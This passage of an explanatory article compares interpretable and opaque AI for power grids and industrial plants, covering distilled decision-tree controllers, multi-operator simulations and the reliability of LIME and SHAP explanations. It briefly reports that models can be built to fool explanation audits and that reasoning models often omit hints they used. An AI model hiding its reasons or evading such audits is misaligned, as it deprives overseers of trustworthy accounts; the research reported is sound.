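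A control room operator may have only some of the measurements that the simulator used. The same readings could then come from a stable or an unstable state, so the data would be noisy again. This might shrink the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, but only because neither could predict well from the available readings. Better sensors could improve both models and widen the gap.

Fault detection includes both easy and hard cases. A typical short circuit draws a very large current, which protective relays have long detected with a simple threshold. A line that has fallen on dry ground may draw less current than an ordinary load, so a threshold can miss it. A complex model that uses the fine detail of the waveform is most useful for these harder faults. If they are only a small part of the test data, the model's advantage on them will have little effect on its overall accuracy.

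### A small average gap can hide missed faults

The earlier detector example, with 100 faults in a million intervals, is an extreme case. Suppose an opaque detector catches 95 of the faults and an interpretable one catches 60, and each raises 9,999 false alarms. Their overall accuracy differs by 35 cases in a million, or 0.0035 percentage points. If the engineers test each detector on a separate million intervals, the standard error of that difference is about 0.014 points, four times the difference itself. Comparing overall accuracy therefore can't reliably distinguish the detector that misses 5 faults from the one that misses 40.

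Recall, the share of faults that each detector catches, reveals the problem in the same tests. The gap in recall is 35 points, with a standard error of about 5. Comparing recall for each type of fault would also show whether the interpretable detector misses slightly more faults of every type or almost all faults of one type.

An opaque model may not be more accurate on rare faults. It has few examples to learn from, while an engineer can use a fault's physics to write a rule for it without any examples. Often there are too few recorded faults to tell which detector is more accurate. If a utility tests each detector on a separate set of 12 examples of a fault, and one catches 11 while the other catches 9, the gap is 17 percentage points with a standard error of about 15.

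## Do controllers that people can inspect perform worse?

A controller's mistake changes the state of the grid it must act on next, whereas a fault detector's mistake doesn't affect its next reading. A copy of a good controller can therefore perform much worse than the original, even if it nearly always makes the same choices.

Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ends the run, such as switching a line in a way that starts a blackout. In runs of 100 steps, it loses about 5 steps on average. In runs of 1,000 steps, it loses about 368. The runs are ten times as long, but the loss is about 75 times as large, because an early mistake forfeits every later step. For a mistake rate ε and a run of T steps,

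expected loss ≈ εT²/2

as long as εT is small. If the controller could recover from every mistake at a fixed cost c, the expected loss would be only cεT.

How much errors accumulate also depends on the process. In the simple model of stability, each step multiplies a deviation by a. If the controller also adds a small error e at every step and a is 0.9, the deviation levels off at e/(1 − a), or ten times e. If a is 1.1, the deviation grows without limit. A rough copy of a controller can therefore perform better on one process than a close copy does on another.

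### How engineers copy a controller into a simpler one

Grid Mind was trained with reinforcement learning, which produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The state is whatever the controller can observe, such as line loads and switch positions. Many algorithms also estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The policy is usually an opaque neural network.

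Policy distillation trains a simpler controller, the student, to copy the decisions of a more complex one, the teacher. In the simplest version, engineers run the teacher, record each state with the action the teacher chose, and fit a decision tree to those pairs. But a good teacher rarely lets the grid get close to a blackout, so the records contain few examples of how to recover. A single mistake may then put the student in a state unlike any in its training data.

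Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm they named VIPER. They built it on an older method, DAgger, which collects states that the student itself visits:

1. Run the teacher and record the states and its actions.
2. Train a decision tree on these records.
3. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and label each one with the action the teacher would have taken there.
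4. Add the new records to the old ones, train another tree, and repeat.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here V(s) is the future reward the teacher can expect from state s. On a quiet night, the teacher might expect a reward of 100, and the worst action might still lead to 98, so the weight is 2. Close to an overload, the worst action might lead to a reward of 0, so the weight is 100. If both states are equally common in the records, the second appears 50 times as often in the training sample.

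Bastani and colleagues used a small example to show that choosing the student that agrees more often with its teacher can mean choosing the worse one. One student always moves left. It agrees with the teacher in every state it passes through except the one where the teacher turns off toward the reward, so it earns nothing. Another student always moves right and disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but it reaches a second reward that is nearly as large.

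Weighting also made the trees smaller. In the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER matched its teacher's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, counting both questions and final answers. DAgger needed 7,967. A tree of three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart.

A 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong also played perfectly in tests. A formal check then found a ball position near the edge of the screen where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues examined this case, found the region where the tree's output was wrong, and corrected the tree by adding one node at the top. A neural network would be much harder to repair so precisely.

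The result was less useful for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The tree scored 4,014 against the neural network's 4,189, a loss of about 4%, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always trace the rules behind a decision in a large VIPER tree, but can't work through a very deep one unaided. The 4% is therefore the loss from using a tree, and a tree small enough to read might lose more. VIPER's trees may also be larger than necessary. They come from CART, the one-question-at-a-time algorithm that Rudin criticised, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

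### A tree with 100 leaves runs a small grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) tried distillation on a simulated power grid. In topology control, an operator relieves an overloaded line by changing how the grid is connected. Each substation has two busbars, conductors that connect lines, generators and customers' loads. Moving a line from one busbar to the other redirects the flow of power without cutting anyone off.

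The experiments used Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. The grid had 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads, and the controller could choose among 219 actions. Each step represented five minutes. A run ended when the grid failed or after 6,048 steps (three weeks).

The teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained it for 200,000 steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and skipped quiet periods so that it would learn mainly from stressed states. They ran the teacher and recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities. They fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to these records. The tree had 199 nodes and was 18 levels deep. For comparison, they also fitted a random forest, which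 had 190,628 nodes.

They tested all the controllers on 100 episodes that they had kept out of training.

| Controller | Lasted one week | Lasted two weeks | Lasted three weeks | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 26 | 8 | 3 | 1,584 |
| Neural teacher | 72 | 53 | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 | 4,728 |
| Random forest | 85 | 72 | 59 | 4,728 |

The tree completed 22 more episodes than its teacher. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the standard error of that gap would be about 7 episodes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the tree still failed to prevent a blackout in 41 of the 100 three-week episodes, and no utility could accept blackouts that often.

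A person can read much of the tree's behaviour from a few branches. The first split is on whether a particular element is connected to a particular busbar. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same rearrangement of substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves give a rearrangement of substation 3. The teacher used 149 different actions in stressed states, but it also relied heavily on these two, so the tree mainly had to learn when to use each.

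### Why the tree outlasted its teacher

The teacher was only partly trained. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, fell during training from about 5.35 to 1.40, equivalent to going from an even choice among about 210 actions to an even choice among four. A policy like this sometimes takes a worse action even when its first preference is right, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this as one reason for the tree's advantage, and they accept that longer training or a different type of network might change the result. They do not report a run in which the teacher always took its most likely action, which would show how much of the gain came from removing the randomness.

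The forest completed the same number of episodes as the tree with almost a thousand times as many nodes, which is also evidence that simplicity was not what helped. The two had their training data and their fixed choices in common.

Agreement with the teacher did not predict performance either. The tree chose the teacher's most likely action in 78.3% of test states and the forest did so in only 63.3%, yet the two lasted equally long. The tree's choice was among the teacher's three most likely actions 99.9% of the time, so when it was not the most likely action, it was almost always the second or third.

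Survival time also doesn't measure how close the grid came to failing. The tree completed one episode despite briefly loading a line above 1.2 times its limit. Grid2Op allows short overloads, but a utility would need to know whether its own equipment can tolerate them. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend contingency checks, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, and a fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

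The tree also relied mostly on busbar connections, whereas the loading of one line mattered most to the teacher's choices. Operators think about switching in terms of busbar connections, which makes the tree easier to audit. But the same connections can occur on a mild afternoon and during a winter peak, and a tree that makes little use of loading could treat the two situations alike. Because the tree and the teacher rely on different information, inspecting the tree shows how it decides but is not a reliable way to learn how the teacher does.

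Dmitruka and Freivalds also claim that the tree is faster, but their timings don't establish this. Total running time works out to about 3.0 milliseconds per step for the tree, 3.1 for the teacher and 3.8 for doing nothing. Doing nothing requires no calculation, so the simulator must account for nearly all of that time.

### Stronger controllers and larger grids

A partly trained PPO policy is not hard to outperform. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) compared PPO on a similar 14-substation grid with a greedy search, which simulates every candidate action one step ahead and takes the best one. The greedy search lasted 2,017 steps on average, 20% longer than PPO's 1,679. The tree in the Dmitruka and Freivalds study outlasted its PPO teacher by 22%. The two studies differ in training and episode length, so the scores aren't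 directly comparable, but a controller with no learning improved on PPO by about as much as the tree did.

Dogoulis and Cordy's controller combines a readable rule with two opaque neural networks. Under the rule, it does nothing until a line's loading crosses a set threshold. The first network then predicts how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each possible action, and the controller keeps only the most promising actions. The second network chooses among them, taking the predicted loading into account. Nobody can follow how either network reaches its output, but engineers can compare the predicted loading with the actual loading.

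| Controller | Mean steps, 14 substations | Mean reward, 36 substations | Time per step, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,679 | 120,541 | 4.1 ms |
| Greedy search | 2,017 | 158,549 | 184.2 ms |
| Dogoulis and Cordy's method | 2,017 | 149,963 | 0.9 ms |

On the 36-substation grid, greedy search still earned the highest reward. It took 184 milliseconds, about 200 times longer than the new method, but this is very little when the controller acts every five minutes. Its larger problem is that it evaluates only one action and one step at a time. The grid has 66,978 possible actions, or about 2.2 billion pairs, and simulating every pair at the same average speed would take about 1.7 hours.

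On a grid with 118 substations, Dogoulis and Cordy's method survived up to 284% longer than PPO. Beating a PPO teacher on a small grid is therefore not evidence that a tree can beat the best opaque controllers. The number of leaves also limits what such a tree could do on a large grid. A tree with 100 leaves can choose among at most 100 different actions, or 0.15% of those available on the 36-substation grid. That might be enough if only a few actions matter, as on the 14-substation grid, but neither study tested this.

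### Tasks where the simple controller loses

Evidence from outside power systems covers many more tasks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled neural networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers, including linear formulas, trees with up to 128 nodes and very small neural networks. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games.

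The students almost always matched their teachers on the easy control tasks, but did worse on average on the robots and Atari games. That average includes some extremely small students, so it overstates the loss from choosing the best simple controller for each task. Some fairly simple students solved Pong and the half-cheetah task, but none solved Seaquest, where the controller receives 180 numbers describing the scene.

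No type of simple controller was best on every task. A small neural network best balanced performance and simplicity in a spacecraft-landing task, while a tree did so in Pong. Kohler and colleagues also found that limiting complexity sometimes improved performance, possibly because a simpler policy is less likely to fit accidents of its training data. They measured interpretability by a program's size and running time and did not test whether people could understand the programs.

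In their results, the number of state variables best predicted how simple a good controller could be. The 14-substation grid seems to be an exception. Counting its components gives about 174 inputs, nearly as many as Seaquest, yet a tree with 100 leaves outperformed its teacher, probably because two actions were enough for most stressed states. A grid on which many substations matter at different times could need a far larger tree, even with the same number of inputs.

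To look for the smallest adequate tree, engineers can remove branches from a distilled tree in stages and run the same benchmark on each version, as *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) proposes. By comparing successive trees, they can see which branches the performance depends on and decide whether an extra 50 nodes are worth reading.

### Rules and optimisation that people can already inspect

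An AI controller would usually replace a utility's written rules and optimisation software. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with transmission operators, notes that people currently change grid topology by hand, based on past practice. Anyone trained in the field can read those procedures and argue with them.

With optimisation, engineers write down a goal, such as the lowest cost, and the limits that any solution must respect, and a solver searches for the best solution. People can read the goal and the limits and check the answer against them, even though few could follow every step of the search. Optimisation has long worked for deciding how much each generator should produce. Choosing a grid's topology is harder because the possible combinations multiply. According to Marchesini and colleagues, a single substation in their larger grids can have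 more than 65,000 configurations, and no practical method yet finds the best topology for a large grid.

An engineering rule can greatly reduce the number of options a controller has to consider. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) counted 178 topology actions on a 14-substation grid, which combine into about 390 billion layouts. They then allowed only actions that would keep the grid running after the loss of any single element. This left 73 actions and cut the number of layouts by a factor of more than a million, to about 330,000. Anyone can understand the reason for this restriction, whatever type of controller chooses among the remaining actions.

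In one case in the same study, readable rules performed worse than a learned policy. Separate agents proposed actions for their own parts of the grid, and a coordinator selected one. Coordinators that followed fixed rules worked well on a grid with five substations, but on the larger grid they no longer matched a coordinator trained by reinforcement learning. The rules were worse for deciding which part of the grid to deal with first than for choosing individual actions.

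Rules also improve learned controllers. Marchesini and colleagues trained several standard algorithms to follow two operating practices, reconnecting lines when possible and leaving the grid alone when it was safe, and all of the algorithms performed far better. In an older comparison of learned and rule-based controllers, *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), scores rose significantly when the controllers checked whether the grid could survive the loss of a line and when they returned it to its original layout. Rules have also done well in open competition. De Mol and colleagues report that an expert system, which applies rules written by specialists, took second place in a 2021 contest to run a simulated grid.

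Dmitruka and Freivalds compared their tree only with its teacher, a forest and doing nothing, so a utility can't tell from their study whether the tree is better than what it already has. Useful baselines would include greedy search and a one-line rule that applies the tree's most common rearrangement of substation 8 whenever a line nears its limit. That rule would make the same choice as the tree in about 90% of the recorded samples. If it lasted nearly as long as the tree, the utility would need neither the tree nor its neural teacher. If it failed early, engineers would know that the other 10% of decisions were the important ones.

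### Several operators on one grid

All of these tests evaluated a controller that ran the whole grid, but real grids have many operators who act separately. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied what happens as more of them adopt AI. This is the RAND working paper in which grid performance slipped as AI spread. Its model has two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much demand to serve. Tapia and colleagues scored the whole system by

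score = benefit of consumption − cost of generation − λ × |mismatch between supply and demand|

where λ is a large penalty. The best achievable score was close to zero.

In each round, the simulation selects one operator at random to choose a new action. The probability of each action a depends on its payoff u(a):

P(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / sum of exp(T·u(a′)) over all available actions a′

A higher T makes the best action more likely, but bad actions are always possible. Tapia and colleagues assume that AI lets operators evaluate every option, so operators with AI can choose any action, while those without it can choose only actions close to their current one.

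There were 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each level of adoption, from one AI-equipped operator of each kind to twelve. When only a few operators had AI, the score rose and stayed near its maximum. With about six or more of each kind, the score rose faster, but more runs later dropped toward a much lower level, around −4.5 million. In the version that reproduced the original model without AI, no run that settled at that level recovered.

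The cause was rare, large mistakes. If a very damaging action has a 0.1% chance in each round, it will occur at least once in 63% of runs of 1,000 rounds. An operator without AI can make only a small mistake, which the next operator can usually offset. An operator with AI can make a large mistake, which the next operator may be unable to offset because it is a generator when the problem requires an aggregator, or because its range of actions is too narrow.

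In its popular account, RAND says that operators without AI struggled to interpret the others' moves, but the working paper's model doesn't include this difficulty. Its operators respond to payoffs and never have to interpret why someone else acted. Making every AI system in the model perfectly readable would therefore change nothing as long as the systems kept the same options and probabilities. In a real control room, understanding another operator's move might well help people respond, but these simulations provide no evidence on that.

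When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI-equipped operators to actions near their current one, the score settled at around −970,000. The restriction prevented the collapse to −4.5 million, but the score was still worse than the roughly −15,000 the system reached when only a few operators had the full range of actions. Giving AI-equipped operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger tendency to pick the best action did not cause a similar drop in the score.

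This is one model, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier results on which they based it. It also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, so a low score does not represent a blackout. Like the eleven voltage devices, it illustrates that controllers can be acceptable individually but unstable together. The tree in the 14-substation study was the only controller on its grid. If two neighbouring utilities each installed one like it, one tree might divert power onto a line that the other had just relieved. Engineers could read both trees in full and still miss this unless they simulated them together.

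## Can an opaque model's explanations be relied on?

A utility that wants to keep an opaque model's accuracy can add a post-hoc explanation, which does not change the model's forecasts, alarms or commands. Communications of the ACM reports that Subhash Lakshminarayana, an engineer at the University of Warwick, considers the lack of explanations a major barrier to using machine-learning alarms in real plants. One popular explanation method, SHAP, already has many uses in power research. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists studies that apply SHAP to grid stability, solar plants and risks to transmission lines.

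An explanation of an opaque model's output can be wrong even when the model is right. NIST has proposed that explanations should correctly reflect how a system works, according to *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a preprint that reviews AI in infrastructure. An explanation therefore has to meet some of the same requirements as the model, including accuracy, completeness and stability.

### How LIME explains one output

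LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case. Suppose a detector reads a pump's vibration and temperature and gives it a fault score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME then takes four steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the current readings and change each copy at random.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the real readings.
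4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results.

The formula has the form

score ≈ b₀ + b₁ × vibration + b₂ × temperature

and LIME reports b₁ and b₂ as the explanation. Engineers call a formula like this a surrogate, because it stands in for the opaque model.

LIME's explanation depends on how much it varies the input in the altered copies it tests. Suppose an alarm sounds when a current exceeds 100 amps, and the current is now 90. If the copies all have currents between 85 and 95 amps, none sets off the alarm, and LIME gives the current a weight of zero. If they range from 70 to 110 amps, some set it off, and the weight is positive. An operator who saw only the first result might conclude that the current doesn't matter.

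### How SHAP divides up an output

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players according to the difference each one makes. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the output being explained and the model's average output.

For any group of inputs S, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual readings and the others take values from past data. With n inputs in total, the share for input i is

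φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order in which the inputs can join count equally. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins S.

For the pump, suppose the average scores are as follows.

| Actual readings used | Average fault score |
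|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Vibration only | 0.40 |
| Temperature only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Vibration adds 0.30 if it joins first and 0.70 if it joins second. Temperature adds 0.10 or 0.50. With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half:

vibration = ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.50

temperature = ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.30

The two shares add up to 0.80, which is exactly the gap between the average score of 0.10 and this pump's score of 0.90.

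A detector with 51 inputs has more than two quadrillion possible groups of inputs, too many to compute. KernelSHAP, a common version that works with any model, estimates the shares from a random sample of groups.

### What the sum does not guarantee

Any two numbers that add up to 0.80 would pass the same check, including 0.80 for temperature and nothing for vibration. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, nevertheless builds its fidelity score on this check:

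fidelity = 1 − (mean squared gap between the output and the sum) / (variance of the output)

The score is useful for checking whether KernelSHAP's sampling error is small. But it equals 1 whenever the shares add up, however SHAP divides them, so it can't show that SHAP credited the right sensor.

The shares also leave out how the inputs work together. High vibration by itself raises the pump's score by 0.30, and high temperature by itself raises it by 0.10. Another 0.40 appears only when both readings are high. SHAP splits that 0.40 equally between the two sensors, so the result looks as if each had acted alone. An operator might then expect the score to fall by 0.50 if the vibration returned to normal, but it would fall by 0.70, to 0.20.

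Explanations can also mislead when sensors normally agree. Suppose two thermometers on the same pump always show the same temperature. One model reads only the first, and another averages the two. Their outputs are identical on all real data, but SHAP gives the first thermometer all of the attribution in one model and half in the other. Both explanations describe their models accurately, but they could mislead an engineer who wants to know about the pump.

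To get these results, SHAP has to mix one thermometer's actual reading with a past reading from the other. Many of these mixtures could never occur in the plant, so the model's response to them may be meaningless. A dishonest vendor could also exploit them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can hide a model's bias from both LIME and SHAP by making the model behave well on such artificial inputs.

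An explanation that divides a model's score among its inputs explains only the score, even if the division is perfect. It doesn't show whether the score is right. For example, if a model gives a healthy pump a fault score of 0.90, the alarm is false, but the inputs' shares still add up to 0.90.

### High fidelity can hide every fault

Fidelity is easier to measure for a surrogate that copies a whole model, because engineers can count how often the two agree. But when faults are rare, this agreement rate can mislead, just as overall accuracy can. Suppose an opaque model reviews 10,000 grid states and correctly flags the 200 that contain faults. A surrogate that calls every state normal misses all 200 faults but agrees with the model on the other 9,800 states, so its fidelity is 98%.

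A second surrogate might agree on 180 of the 200 faults but raise 300 alarms that the model doesn't. Its fidelity is only 96.8%, yet it is far more useful to someone who wants to know what sets off the alarm. In general, if F is the fidelity and p is the share of states that the model flags, the surrogate could be wrong about as much as

(1 − F) / p

of the flagged states, up to all of them. To guarantee that it misrepresents no more than a tenth of the alarms when p is 2%, F has to be at least 99.8%. Measuring agreement on the flagged states separately is much simpler.

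LIME's surrogate only has to match the model near one case, but the same thing can happen there if very few of the altered copies cross the alarm threshold. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) found that LIME matched models less closely than a newer variant on the datasets it tested, although the same paper introduced that variant.

Engineers often test SHAP and LIME explanations by removing the inputs ranked highest and measuring how much the output changes. This test doesn't always distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the score for LIME on a neural network fell from 0.984 to 0.734 as the number of removed features rose from 3 to 82. On an XGBoost model, the scores for both LIME and SHAP stayed at about 0.62 throughout. A score that stays the same however many features are removed is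 poor evidence that either method ranked them correctly.

### When the explanation changes and the decision does not

An explanation should change when the model's reasons change, so a stability test has to track the model's output as well as its explanations. Patel tracked both in an experiment with a random forest trained on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. He froze the model and explained its predictions for 120 people, then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using 3, 5 or 10 bands and two ways of drawing them. He also reran each explanation method on unchanged data to see how much its random sampling affected the results.

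The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP value for age changed by a large amount. A change counts as large if it is bigger than 95% of the changes that came from rerunning SHAP alone.

The change in SHAP's results doesn't prove that SHAP was unreliable, because the forest received a different age, and its estimated probability could shift without changing the predicted class. Patel shows that KernelSHAP's result is exactly what it would give for the unchanged model with the rounded ages, so the change comes partly from the input. The ranking of the features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same, so the order was much more dependable than the size of each feature's share.

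LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. In four of the six conditions, rounding the ages changed LIME's raw figure for age no more than rerunning LIME did. Without that comparison, an analyst could easily have mistaken random noise for an effect of the rounding.

Census data can't show how stable explanations are in a control room, where results may vary by task. The energy-systems study that scored SHAP by its sum also recalculated SHAP after small changes to the inputs. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* reports stable explanations for its fault detectors but highly sensitive ones for its energy neural network. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) tests how explanations respond to small input changes, inputs that duplicate each other, model updates and the passage of time.

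Krishna and colleagues, whom Patel cites, found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners resolve these disagreements with improvised rules. With most data, nobody can tell which method was right. Data from staged attacks on industrial plants is more informative because the attackers recorded which component they tampered with.

### Finding the sensor under attack

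Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) ran the broadest of these tests in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. They used 67 manipulations from two water systems in Singapore that operators attacked on purpose, and 89 in a simulated chemical plant. Each manipulation replaced the readings of a sensor, or of an actuator such as a pump or valve, with false values.

The neural networks in the study learn to predict the plant's next readings from the previous 50. When the total prediction error passes a threshold, an alarm sounds. The alarm doesn't identify the affected component, so an operator facing dozens of signals needs to know where to look first. The simplest method is to rank the signals by prediction error.

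When signals in the larger set were ranked by error, the top signal was the right one in only 8% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector. Earlier studies had reported good results for this ranking, but on fewer attacks. One found the right component among the top few signals in eight of ten attacks, and another succeeded on both attacks it tested.

At the moment of the alarm, more sophisticated methods did no better than ranking signals by error. Fung and colleagues scored each method by the average position of the tampered signal in its list, as a fraction of the list's length. A perfect score would be 0, and random ordering would give about 0.5. SHAP scored 0.224 with one of the neural networks, or about 11th place out of 51, while ranking by error scored 0.187.

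Part of the problem may be that SHAP explains one number at a time, while the detector predicts every signal. Fung and colleagues therefore applied SHAP to the signal with the largest prediction error. If that signal is only reacting to the attack, SHAP explains the reaction rather than the attack itself.

The timing of an alarm strongly affected how well it could be explained. In one attack, someone set a chemical sensor to a false value, which made part of the plant shut down. The detector took more than 100 seconds to raise the alarm, and by then many other readings had drifted. An alarm can also come too early for a good explanation, because most of the 50 readings still date from before the attack. SHAP's score was 0.279 for alarms in the first 50 time steps, 0.113 for the next 50 and 0.182 after that. Only 10 of the 103 alarms fell in the middle period.

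Fung and colleagues then gave each method a window that began exactly when the attack did. The table shows the results for the same neural network, and lower values are better. A saliency map measures how strongly each input affects the total error, and LEMNA is a method related to LIME and designed for security work.

| Method | At the alarm | Window starting with the attack | Same window, attacks the detector missed |
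|---|---|---|---|
| Largest prediction error | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

Operators can't use this window during an emergency because nobody in the control room knows when the attack began. Afterwards, an investigator can try different start times on stored data. The last column suggests this could be worthwhile even for attacks that never set off an alarm.

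Accuracy also depended on what the attacker changed. With the better window, SHAP scored 0.059 for actuators with a continuous range and 0.275 for those with fixed settings, such as an open or closed valve. Fung and colleagues think the methods do worse on valves because they treat "open" and "closed" as points on a continuous scale. Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones, and operators are also less likely to notice them without help. A weighted average of three methods did better than any one of them, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

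### Later tests on industrial data

In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) got an even worse result for KernelSHAP on one of the same water plants. KernelSHAP's top three signals included 5.5% of the true causes, while three picked at random from the plant's 51 signals would include 5.9% on average. The detector itself was good, with a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%, so operators could have relied on its alarms but not on KernelSHAP's explanations of them.

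Mishra and colleagues blame the impossible mixtures of readings. When KernelSHAP replaces a flow reading with a past value, it may choose one from a time when the pump was off. The detector then sees a running pump with no flow, and its reaction to that goes into the explanation. Their own method looks for the three normal periods in which all the other signals were most similar, and borrows the flow reading only from those:

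share of signal j = average of [score with the actual readings − score with j's borrowed readings]

The best-performing method found 53.7% of the causes, and a version of the Shapley method adapted to time series found 39.3%. The general idea behind SHAP may therefore be sound even where the standard tool fails. But the inventors of the best-performing method made this comparison, and their method still missed nearly half of the causes. Fung's team found SHAP clearly better than chance on similar data, using different detectors and a different measure. A plant operator can't assume that either result will hold in their own plant.

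Mishra and colleagues also tried their method on an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They added artificial faults to chosen sensors and report that the method consistently found the faults, though they give no success rate for the furnace in the main results. Any plant operator can run a similar test on the plant's own data before trusting an explanation.

Other evidence is weaker. *ASTRO* (2026) presents a SHAP chart of one confirmed attack in which the targeted sensors stand out, and treats it as confirmation that the detector located the attack correctly. One success is little evidence about the attacks for which there is no chart. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) calls LIME, SHAP and LEMNA impractical for large water systems, because they score components separately and miss how sensors and actuators interact.

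Because a plant's components interact, an explanation can be faithful to the detector and still send a technician to the wrong place. In a tank overflow described in *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026), an attacker fixed the tank's level sensor at a low value. A controller that trusts this reading will keep filling the tank, so the valves and pumps behave abnormally even though they are working as designed. An explanation that points to a valve may correctly identify what the detector reacted to, but the technician needs to check the sensor. The study does not claim that its method separates cause from effect, and leaves this to people who know the plant's control logic.

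*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) tries to build cause and effect into the model instead. In an attack on a level sensor in the same plant, the model gave the sensor a causal strength of 0.89, compared with 0.34 for a valve and 0.28 for a pump. The paper reports that the model identified the main cause 29.7% better than existing methods, but these are again the developers' own figures.

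### Reasons written by language models

Language models can turn scores like these into ordinary sentences. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) uses one to suggest which actuator might have caused an alarm and what an operator should check. The study measured how well the system detects anomalies but evaluated its explanations qualitatively. If the underlying attribution is wrong, a fluent sentence will repeat the error and may make it more convincing.

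When a language model gives the advice itself, it can also write out its reasons, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the written reasoning should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

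Those models were from early 2025, and the questions came from general tests, so the percentages may not apply to a current grid adviser. A utility could run the same test with its own material, for example by adding a note that the previous shift suspected transformer 4 and checking whether the model changes its diagnosis without mentioning the note. Researchers have also reported that the reasoning of some recent models has become harder for people to read.

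An operator can at least check the facts in a written reason. If the model recommends switching off a line because it is at 104% of its limit, the operator can look up the loading. This catches a false reading, but it can't show that the loading led to the recommendation.

### What imperfect explanations are still good for

Developers can use an explanation that is often wrong, because they have time to test it. Suppose SHAP attributes much of a prediction that a power transformer will fail to the date of its last inspection. The model may have learned that crews inspect transformers they already suspect are faulty. A developer can retrain the model without the inspection date and see whether it still predicts failures. If the explanation was wrong, the test has wasted an afternoon of the developer's time. An operator with a minute to act can't run that test, which is one reason to consider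 an interpretable model for such decisions.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give examples of repairs that worked. In one, a concept bottleneck model that graded knee arthritis from X-rays performed significantly better when experts corrected the concepts it had estimated. They also argue that explanations should meet three scientific standards: they should be falsifiable, so that a test could prove them wrong; reproducible, so that the same explanation holds across repeated runs and new data; and able to predict how the model will behave in cases nobody has tried.

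Lee and colleagues illustrate the second standard with a translation model. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and one part of the network is active whenever such a person appears. That part could represent "doctor" or "male", and more data of the same kind would not show which. The same problem arises in a plant where a pump and a valve always operate together. To tell them apart, an engineer has to find or create a case where only one is operating.

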